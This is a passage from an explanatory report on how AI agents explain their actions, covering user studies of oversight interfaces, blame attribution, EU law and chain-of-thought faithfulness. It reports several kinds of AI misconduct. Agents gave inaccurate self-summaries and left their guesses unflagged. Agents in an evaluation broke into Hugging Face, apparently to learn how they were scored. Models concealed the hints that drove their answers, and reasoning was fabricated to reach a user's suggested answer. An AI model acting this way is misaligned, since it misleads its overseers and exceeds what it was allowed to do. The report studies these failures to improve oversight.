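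In the first study, participants had the agent order a Hawaiian pizza, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The participants and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

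Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. It could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the trace showed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

The second study tested three shorter summaries. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were right on tasks it had already finished. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

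| Summary | What it contained | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

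The specification did best and the flowchart worst, but the samples were small. For wrong answers, people made 15 correct judgements out of 23 with the specification and 9 out of 23 with the flowchart. Each summary was also used with a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People spent about a third longer with the specification, and they consulted the original trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from the extra time and the trace.

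### Why a reasonable process reassures people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows little except the steps. The hotel agent's flowchart might show it searching for hotels in Lisbon, filtering by date, comparing prices and booking. Those steps would look sensible even if the agent had filtered for the wrong week.

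A plan can be rational in Malle's sense, meaning it fits the agent's goal and beliefs, even if the agent misread a price, skipped half a page or started from a false belief. Participants also compared the agent's steps with what they would have done. This helps people spot a strange plan, but does little to help them notice when the agent carries out a sound plan badly.

Seeing the process did help when a whole step was missing. One participant caught an error because the agent had skipped a required check on whether a reviewer had a child. Others felt lost without the process, and one complained that the specification broke up the context. So an overseer probably needs to see the steps, but shouldn't assume the agent performed them correctly just because they make sense. Experienced developers seem to make a similar assumption. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and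 Passi, 2026) cites research in which developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### Faster, surer and no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that put the specification next to the trace. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked every item to the part of the trace that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

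The table gives the effects as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Effect (*g*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
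| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary interface. The new design therefore seems to have helped people find errors sooner, but not find more of them.

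A sample of 12 is too small to settle much. The interval for accuracy includes both a large benefit and a moderate harm, and the interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. That result is based on 11 missed errors per interface and was one of several comparisons. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed any difference between the interfaces. The rise in misplaced confidence is concerning, but it needs to be tested in a larger study.

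This plausibly happened because the researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the trace, so if the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. The tick repeated the agent's claim but looked like the result of an inspection. Unless something checks such claims against what the agent did, a tidier display may only make them more persuasive. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, which is the same mistake people made with the flowchart.

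### Checks that miss the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows where people fail to correct an agent's mistakes, and so what an explanation would have to supply, although the study did not compare explanations. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks and a comment revealed the problem.

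People easily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. The fix rate varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate is weak evidence about coding agents in general.

One task was to add up a member's charges. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

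Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect. People did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but they checked something specific to the task's requirements in only 40, as opposed to rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its work. This was the largest drop, and it came from people who were willing to check but didn't know what to check. People produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30, and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

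A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds up, a general warning that the agent makes mistakes will wear off quickly, and users will need to be told which part of their current task is doubtful.

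### Auditing a spreadsheet agent

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues describe Pista, a Microsoft Excel agent designed to give users that kind of help while it is still working. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it explains what it did and why, and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask questions or correct that step alone. If a correction affects later steps, Pista reruns them on a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison.

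Sixteen people did one financial task with Pista and one with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five scored parts. People completed 53% of the parts with Pista and 50% with the stripped-down version. They found an average of 2.1 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, but these counts include problems that the tool pointed out, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference.

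Other results favoured Pista more clearly. When asked what the agent had done and why, participants made 4.4 relevant points on average after using it, compared with 2.9. Their instructions were 13 words long instead of 28, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. They also felt more in control. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which is worrying because the finished spreadsheets were about equally good.

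Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work lets people catch errors they would miss in a review afterwards. Participants said this had happened to them, but the scores provide little support for the claim. The plain agent lacked the pauses, explanations, formulas and branches, so the experiment can't show which of these accounted for the difference in people's understanding.

The researchers also conclude that, once people could correct a single step, their main remaining difficulty was putting the correction into words. An explanation may help if it describes something the user can edit. For example, when one formula fills 500 cells, a list of the changed cells gives the user nothing to rewrite. The formula itself is a mechanistic explanation of all 500 values, and it is what the user needs to repair.

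### When an assumption is more useful than a goal

An overseer usually knows the agent's goal already, because they set it. Everyone in the aquarium task knew that the agent was trying to compare the price of annual passes with that of daily tickets. They didn't know that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington, which a real user could have corrected at once. Similarly, with the refund bug, "I wanted to calculate the member's balance" would be just as true if the code were correct, but from "I assumed that refunds don't affect the balance" the user can work out what to test and change.

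A stated assumption is a belief reason, and it seems most useful when the request left something open and the user knows the answer. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, people said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the experiment, which makes sense because the tasks came from a benchmark and participants had no family or budget of their own to check them against. Pista also lists decisions the user may want to make before it starts work, such as how to handle missing values, and several participants said this alerted them to discrepancies they would have missed.

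Explanations that state the system's beliefs may not help when the user knows nothing that the system doesn't. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) asked 80 people to check and correct a language model's solutions to mathematical word problems. One group read ordinary step-by-step solutions. The other read solutions that labelled each step's goal, premises and result and let readers trace where each premise came from.

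People found the labelled solutions more useful and easier to use, but judged only 62% of them correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary format. Only 13 of the 37 people with labelled solutions correctly identified at least one mistake, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group. Among those people, feedback led the model to a correct answer for 36% of the wrong labelled solutions, compared with 60% in the ordinary format. The differences in judgement and correction were not statistically significant, so the labels may have done no harm. Schröppel suspects that length cancelled out the labels' benefits, since the labelled solutions were about three times as long. Another possible reason is that the premises came from the problem or from earlier steps, so readers had no private knowledge to check them against.

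A stated goal is more useful when the agent may be pursuing something the user didn't ask for. If the hotel agent chose the more expensive room to collect loyalty points, all its beliefs about the dates and prices could be true, and the user would still need to know about the points. Users also need to know the agent's goal to tell which assumptions matter. The specification included both assumptions and goals, which it stated as requirements, so the Magentic-UI studies can't show how much each contributed.

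Lists of assumptions can be incomplete because they contain only what somebody thought to include. Two participants in the third study worried that a short list meant the overview had left things out. The researchers wrote these lists by hand, so the studies provide no evidence that an agent can reliably list its own assumptions. For example, if an agent guesses the youth price without identifying it as a guess, it can't report it as one.

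### When only the mechanism locates the fault

Some failures involve no mistaken goal or belief. If the coding agent had meant to subtract refunds but wrote the wrong line, its stated assumptions would all be correct and the code would still be wrong. In Malle's terms, writing the wrong line would be unintentional, so it would have a cause but no reason. The user would have to find the error by reading or testing the code.

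Robotics researchers faced this problem before language-model agents were common. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed people a simulated robot that was supposed to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter but stopped partway through. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy, but they didn't have to notice the failure, since the robot had plainly stopped.

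After a first round without explanations, participants saw 12 more failures with one of five kinds of help:

- no explanation
- the action that failed ("could not find the object")
- the failed action and its cause (something was hiding the object)
- the failed action and the last action that had succeeded (the robot had finished scanning)
- the failed action, its cause and the last success

The researchers excluded people who had identified everything correctly in the first round, which left 70 non-experts. Explanations that gave the cause improved people's diagnoses more than explanations that named only the failed action or no explanation. They also helped people choose a remedy, though the advantage was statistically significant only over no explanation. Including the robot's last success improved both diagnosis and choice of remedy compared with no explanation, perhaps because it ruled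 out the steps the robot had already completed.

Overall, the fullest explanation worked best. It helped especially with internal faults, which people couldn't see in the scene. The groups had only 13 to 15 people each. Every failure also had one cause from a set of six and one matching remedy, so real breakdowns would be harder. In a second study with 41 people, explanations generated by a neural network produced results similar to the handwritten ones, even in an office the network had not seen in training.

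Das and colleagues had considered a more reason-like approach, in which a system learns to justify its actions as ordinary people would. They rejected it because such justifications don't reveal the process behind a decision, so people can't use them to distinguish faults that look alike. For example, a robot may fail to pick up a carton of milk because the carton is out of reach, because something is hiding it, or because the vision software has merged it with the object next to it. The robot was trying to pick up the milk in every case, so a person needs to know the cause of the failure to decide whether to move the carton, clear the table or call the manufacturer.

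The same is true of an agent that lacks a tool. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked a coding agent to compare two ways of building a chat application and present the results as a web page. The agent did the research but never produced the page. The researchers' system, VibeTrace, drew the agent's actions as a branching diagram and marked three failures in red. One came from a search tool's usage limit and did no lasting damage, because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent had no tool for writing files. It first tried to put all its notes into a single command, which was too long, and then called a writing tool that it didn't have. The fix was to grant write access. The user would not have learned this from knowing that the agent wanted to save its notes, because the problem was a missing enabling factor.

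In a controlled test, 20 people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it. They got 95% right with the diagrams, taking an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with ordinary logs. The questions told people what to look for, so the test measured how well they could follow a run and diagnose a failure, but not whether they would notice one unprompted. Both displays showed the agent's activity, so the result is better evidence about how to present a mechanistic account than about whether to give one.

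Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly used coding agents. The interviewees wanted to know why failures happened, but they doubted the summaries that agents wrote about their own work, which often described actions without evidence that the agent had performed them. The user with the missing web page did learn the root cause from a summary at the end of the run, but he had already looked at the failed actions and could check the summary against them.

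## How does the kind of explanation change who is held responsible?

The explanation users receive for an agent's mistake may affect whom they hold responsible. Suppose the hotel user's trip goes ahead on the original dates, so they paid an extra 210 euros over seven nights for free cancellation they didn't need. They could blame the agent, themselves for writing "provisional", the developer that trained the agent, or the deployer, the company that offers it to the public (here, a travel website).

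### How people blame one another

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the questions people consider before they blame someone:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it?
3. Did they do it intentionally?
4. If so, did their reasons justify it?
5. If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

The third question is whether the act was intentional. If someone smashed a car window on purpose, blame depends on their reason. Rescuing a child from a hot car justifies the act, while stealing a bag makes it worse. If someone smashed the window by accident, they had no reason for doing it, so people ask whether they had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as physically prevent it.

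These two paths match Malle's distinction between reason and cause explanations. A reason explanation of an AI agent's action should therefore lead listeners to judge the agent's reasons, while a mechanistic one should lead them to ask who ought to have fixed the mechanism. Malle and colleagues developed the theory for humans, so researchers would need to test this prediction on machines.

Plenty of evidence shows that capacity matters. People don't blame someone for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may if a change of diet would have counteracted it. In another experiment that Malle and colleagues cite, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when something drew their attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. A counterfactual explanation could therefore increase blame just by mentioning what someone might have done differently. There is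 less direct evidence about obligation, because most studies describe people who obviously had a duty to prevent the harm. In cases involving AI, people often disagree mainly about who had that duty.

People who blame someone are also expected to say why. Malle and colleagues point out that people can say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* adds that communities set standards of evidence for blame because blaming has downsides, including for the person who does it. An explanation of an agent's behaviour provides some of this evidence, so whoever writes the explanation partly controls which accusations other people can defend.

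Some researchers dispute that blame comes at the end of such an orderly process. Alicke (2000) argues in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that people react spontaneously to a harmful event and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, suggests that people may go back and forth between blaming someone, working out what caused the harm and imagining what could have happened instead. If so, an explanation may make little difference to a customer who is already angry with the travel website.

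### One booking, several parties to blame

The table applies the theory to the hotel booking.

| Explanation | Question it helps answer | Who might get the blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I wanted you to be able to cancel without losing money." | Did the agent's reason justify the cost? | The agent, but not much |
| "I wanted to earn the website a higher commission." | Did the agent's reason justify the cost? | The agent, and the deployer if it set this goal |
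| "With firm dates in the request, I would have booked the cheaper room." | Could the user have prevented it? | The user |
| "Training rewarded caution with other people's money." | Could the developer have prevented it? | The developer |
| "The agent had access to a payment card and no spending limit." | Could someone have restricted the agent? | The deployer, or the user who supplied the card |
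| "The word 'provisional' weighed most in the choice." | Did the fault lie in the request or in the training? | The user or the developer |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so a website owner who didn't want to pay compensation could mention only the user's wording, and the user's lawyer could mention only the missing spending limit, without either lying.

Malle and colleagues also think people blame only agents who can understand norms and change their behaviour to follow them. Someone who doubts that software can do this may not blame an AI agent even for acting on a bad reason. They may take the reason as evidence about whoever gave the agent its priorities.

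### Does a machine's stated reason change the blame?

Experiments have mostly found no effect of the kind of explanation on who is held responsible. Banks and Koban, in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021), first asked 348 people in the United States why a robot or a human had responded in a certain way to moral dilemmas. From the answers they derived five rules that such an agent might follow: do whatever helps itself, helps others, is logical, is good or is normal.

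In the second study, 410 people watched a video of a humanoid robot called Ray stating one of these rules as its own. They then watched Ray describe seven morally ambiguous things it had done, such as cheating at trivia to get even with a cheating opponent. After each description, they rated from 1 to 7 how good Ray's response was and how responsible Ray was for it.

Ray's rule had no significant overall effect on either rating, or on trust. Ratings of goodness differed by rule in only one of the seven situations, in which Ray harmed someone to protect its friends. People judged this most harshly when Ray had said that it helps others (3.3) and most leniently when it had said that it does what is logical (4.3). People may hold a robot to a higher standard when it claims to be kind, but Banks and Koban found no significant difference between any two rules when they compared them in pairs.

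In the third study, 76 students met Ray in person before the pandemic ended the research early. Again, the rule had no overall effect on responsibility. The one exception was when Ray freed a child from a bully's trap and put the bully in it. Students held Ray less responsible for this if it had said it does what is normal (4.0, compared with 5.1 to 5.7 for the other rules). Banks and Koban think this effect may be real, but acknowledge their few significant results could be due to chance.

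These studies varied the content of Ray's principles and never gave a mechanistic explanation, so they can't show whether replacing reasons with mechanisms would shift the blame. Ray also stated its rule only once, before describing anything it had done. When asked which rule Ray followed, about a third of the online participants chose a different rule from the one they had just heard.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, used explanations of particular decisions and asked people to judge the humans involved as well as the machine. In their first study, 209 people in the United States read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. One group read no explanation, the second read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and the third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated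 from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

Two more studies, with 406 and 538 people, were set in a hospital. An AI system classified a patient named Taylor as non-critical, and after an eight-hour wait she either received medication or died. The third study added explanations based on race, because the earlier explanations described discrimination so plainly illegal that no real company would admit to it. In the table, the results for the explanations combine all three studies, and the results for the patient's death combine the two hospital studies.

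| Difference between the stories | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the company or hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary explanation instead of none | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A discriminatory explanation | Almost no effect | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| The patient died | Smaller increase | Smaller increase | Largest increase |

Explanations affected blame only when they were discriminatory. In the theory of blame, a bad reason increases blame for whoever acted on it. Here the machine had supposedly acted on the bad reason, yet people mainly blamed its developer. They may have assumed that the developer wrote the discriminatory rule, or should have noticed that the system had learned it. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer decides how the system works, and the hospital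 decides whether to rely on it for emergency patients.

Blame for the machine depended much more on whether people thought that machines could be blamed at all. Some participants justified their ratings with statements like "blame cannot be assigned to software" and gave the system almost no blame. Others emphasised its part in the decision and blamed it about as much as the humans. A statistical model that included these attitudes explained about 44% of the variation in blame for the machine, compared with only 3% without them. This comparison is partly circular, because the attitudes came from people's justifications of the same ratings, and someone who wrote "the system is to blame" would have rated it as blameworthy.

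Like Ray's rules, the explanations in these studies don't separate reasons from mechanisms. "Because she is a woman" could be either one, and so could "because the dates were provisional". Nobody seems to have tested the comparison that matters most for this question, in which people read about the same harmful action, explained by either a reason or a mechanism, and then assign blame.

### Working out who broke the rules

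People need to know who did what before they can blame the right party. Omeiza (2022) studied whether explanations help people identify who has broken a traffic rule in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. He showed 101 people in the UK pictures of 24 traffic scenes involving a self-driving car, with a different kind of caption for each of four groups. Participants then took a 30-question quiz on new scenes without captions. Ten questions asked who had or hadn't broken the rules.

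| Caption | What it contained | Average quiz score, out of 30 | Average rating of the explanations, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What | The car's action, with no reason | 16.1 | 2.8 |
| What if | The outcome if the car had acted differently | 15.5 | 3.3 |
| Why | The circumstances and usually the relevant rule | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| Why not | Why the car didn't do something else, usually with the relevant rule | 20.2 | 3.3 |

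The "why not" group did significantly better than every other group on the ten questions about who had broken the rules. People rated the "why" explanations highest, so the most popular explanation was again not the most useful. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues conclude in *Towards Accountability* that explanations, especially contrastive ones, can improve accountability if they give causes.

However, the captions differed in more than form. Participants had to learn unfamiliar road signs, and the "why" and "why not" captions taught them the rules, while the "what" captions did not. The "why not" captions for near misses and collisions stated the rule emphatically, which may have helped people more than the contrast did. A fairer test would include the rule in every caption.

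The captions also indicated who was at fault. In the near misses and collisions, another road user had broken the rules, and Omeiza's template for a "why not" caption after a collision included a slot for stating why the self-driving car was right. Participants therefore learned to identify who was at fault from explanations that cleared the car. The study can't show whether they would have noticed if the car had been at fault and its caption had been just as confident.

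### Reasons for the person who must answer

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn for themselves create a "responsibility gap". The people who make and use such a machine may not be able to predict or control what it does, and so may not be fit to take responsibility for it. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues propose a way to close the gap in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022). Their argument has four steps:

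1. To close the gap, there often has to be a person, known as a human in the loop, who is directly responsible for each decision based on an AI system's output.
2. A person can be responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are deciding.
3. The human in the loop therefore needs an explanation of the system's recommendation.
4. Reason explanations are especially well suited to this.

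The argument is most persuasive when the person disagrees with the system's recommendation. Suppose a recruiter wants to interview Taylor but the system recommends rejecting her. If the system only highlights two lines of her CV, the recruiter has to guess what is wrong with them. If the explanation is that the job requires three years' experience and she has only two, the recruiter can decide whether her other work makes up for the missing year, and can defend either decision to Taylor. With no explanation, the recruiter can only follow the recommendation or ignore it, and would struggle to justify either.

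The recruiter does seem responsible for agreeing to use a system that doesn't explain itself. But the first step requires responsibility for rejecting Taylor in particular, not for using the system in general. Another objection is that an AI system may have no reasons to give. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues reply in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own reasons, starting from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. Even if a system has reasons, it might not report them accurately, and a recruiter given a false reason would be confident but misinformed.

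Involving a person in an AI system's decisions also exposes that person to blame. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people considered accidents where a human driver and a partly automated car had both made mistakes, and blamed the driver more. The study didn't vary the explanations, but it suggests that a recruiter who approves an AI system's bad recommendation might get more than their fair share of the blame, even if the system's developer could have prevented the error more easily.

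### The machine as scapegoat

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can have the opposite effect to the one Schmidt and colleagues want. A system that gives reasons for its decisions may seem to act intentionally, and therefore to deserve blame. Its designers could encourage this impression by talking about what the system decided and saying little about how they built it.

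Lima and colleagues also worry about the people affected by a decision. If a bank's system tells an applicant that more collateral would have secured the loan, the refusal can look like the applicant's own doing. But the applicant may have no more collateral to offer, and had no say in how the system weighs it. The third explanation in the hotel table works the same way. The user could have written that the dates were firm, but only if they had known in advance how much that word would matter.

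The 2023 experiments offer little support for the first worry. Explanations did not make people blame the machine more or its developer less. People who emphasised the machine's part in the decision blamed the developer about a third of a point more on the seven-point scale. But the participants read one-sentence explanations of a single decision, and nobody was trying to shift the blame. An agent that defends its choices fluently in conversation might have more effect, especially if the company selling it keeps repeating what the agent wanted. The experiments did not test the second worry, because participants never rated how much Taylor was to blame.

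Lima and colleagues still think explanations are necessary. They recommend systems that people can understand directly over systems that generate justifications afterwards, and they advise against explanations that emphasise the machine's agency. They also want designers to record who made which decisions, from commissioning a system to investigating its failures. They favour binding regulation because designers may not take responsibility voluntarily. For the hotel agent, such records might show who decided that it needed no spending limit, information the agent may have no way to access.

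### The break-in at Hugging Face

A recent case involves both kinds of explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is a reason explanation, which encourages people to judge the agents.

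California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The allegation depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and should have done more to prevent it, not on what the agents wanted. People ask these same questions about unintentional harm.

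Both accounts could be true. If METR identified the real motive, developers should watch for similar behaviour in other evaluations where agents don't know how they are being scored. The motive wouldn't excuse OpenAI, and could count against it if the company had reason to expect agents to act this way. But someone who heard only about the motive might blame the agents and never ask about the safeguards.

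### The legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Taylor could ask the company that rejected her for such an explanation. The hotel user would have no such right, because booking a room is not one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

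The article doesn't specify whether the explanation must give reasons or mechanisms. The system's role sounds like a question about causes, while the main elements of a decision could easily be the reasons for it. The deployer must provide the explanation, but it may know little about how the developer trained the system. Taylor might therefore receive a good account of the company's hiring procedure and still not learn why the system scored her badly.

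The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from those duties, so it arguably already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for deciding which systems those are, so people may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

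European data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that providing a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that a company could instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation could help the woman challenge an error in her data but, as Lima and colleagues warn, could also make the refusal look like her own fault.

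## Are the reasons a language model gives its actual reasons?

A belief-desire-intention agent can explain an action by reading out the goals and beliefs its program used to choose it. If the hotel agent runs on a language model, it has no such list. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating which token should come next given all the text so far. It answers "why did you book the more expensive room?" by the same process it would use to write a poem or make up an excuse for a character in a novel. Its training text is full of explanations people gave for their choices, so it can produce a plausible one even if it doesn't match what led to the booking.

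Some of the causes may also lie outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of the task. If the harness passes on only the first twenty search results, the model might sincerely report that it chose the best room available even though a better one was twenty-first on the list.

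### Reasoning before an action and explanations after it

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so it can influence the answer or action. An explanation that the user requests after the model makes a booking can't have influenced that booking. It can still be true, but only if the model has some access to what led to the booking or works it out correctly from the record.

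Reasoning that comes before an action doesn't necessarily cause it, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them to see whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. A tester could do the same with the hotel agent by changing "the dates may move" to "the dates are firm" in its reasoning and letting it continue. If it still booked the refundable room, that sentence probably made no difference. If it booked the cheaper room, the sentence mattered, but other influences could still be missing from the reasoning.

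### Planting a cause

Researchers need to know at least part of the truth to judge whether an explanation is right. Turpin and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced a cause themselves and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. They showed the model several worked examples before each question. In one version, they reordered the options in these examples so that the correct answer was always (A).

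In one test, a model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. When the prompt included ordinary examples, the model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that players do shoot from outside the eighteen-yard box, and it answered that the sentence was plausible. When the answer to every example was (A), the model wrote that "the eighteen" probably came from American football or golf, and it chose (A), implausible. Across 13 kinds of task, biases planted in the prompts cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models almost never mentioned these biases in their explanations.

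In 2025, Anthropic adapted the test for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as an answer in the question's metadata.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

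Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models learned to use hints more often but mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

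Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. How often a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's apparent opinion (53.9%).

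The newer of the two DeepSeek models is probably better at this test, with a rate of 89.9% compared with 39% for the older one. Different researchers scored them, and the scoring method can change the result considerably. But when three automatic methods were applied to the same 10,276 cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points, much less than the difference between the two models. It is less certain that the newer model is better at reporting ordinary influences, because a planted hint is an odd thing to find in an exam question and a model may mention it for that reason. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

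Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences. Either way, a hotel customer who sees only the agent's closing message may miss an influence that its reasoning mentions.

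### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes look for the cause inside the model instead of planting one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for tracing which internal features of a model lead to each word it writes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

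The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model did it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. If so, a model could get better at a task without getting better at describing how it does it, and the same might be true of choosing hotels.

Researchers using this method also found Claude working backwards. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude sometimes took an answer the user had suggested and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it did compute the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. So the same model can give faithful and unfaithful explanations, and a reader can't tell which is which from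 the writing.

These are a few short examples, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. In 2025, a person needed several hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent's run can be thousands of times longer than that.

### Explanations that help predict the model

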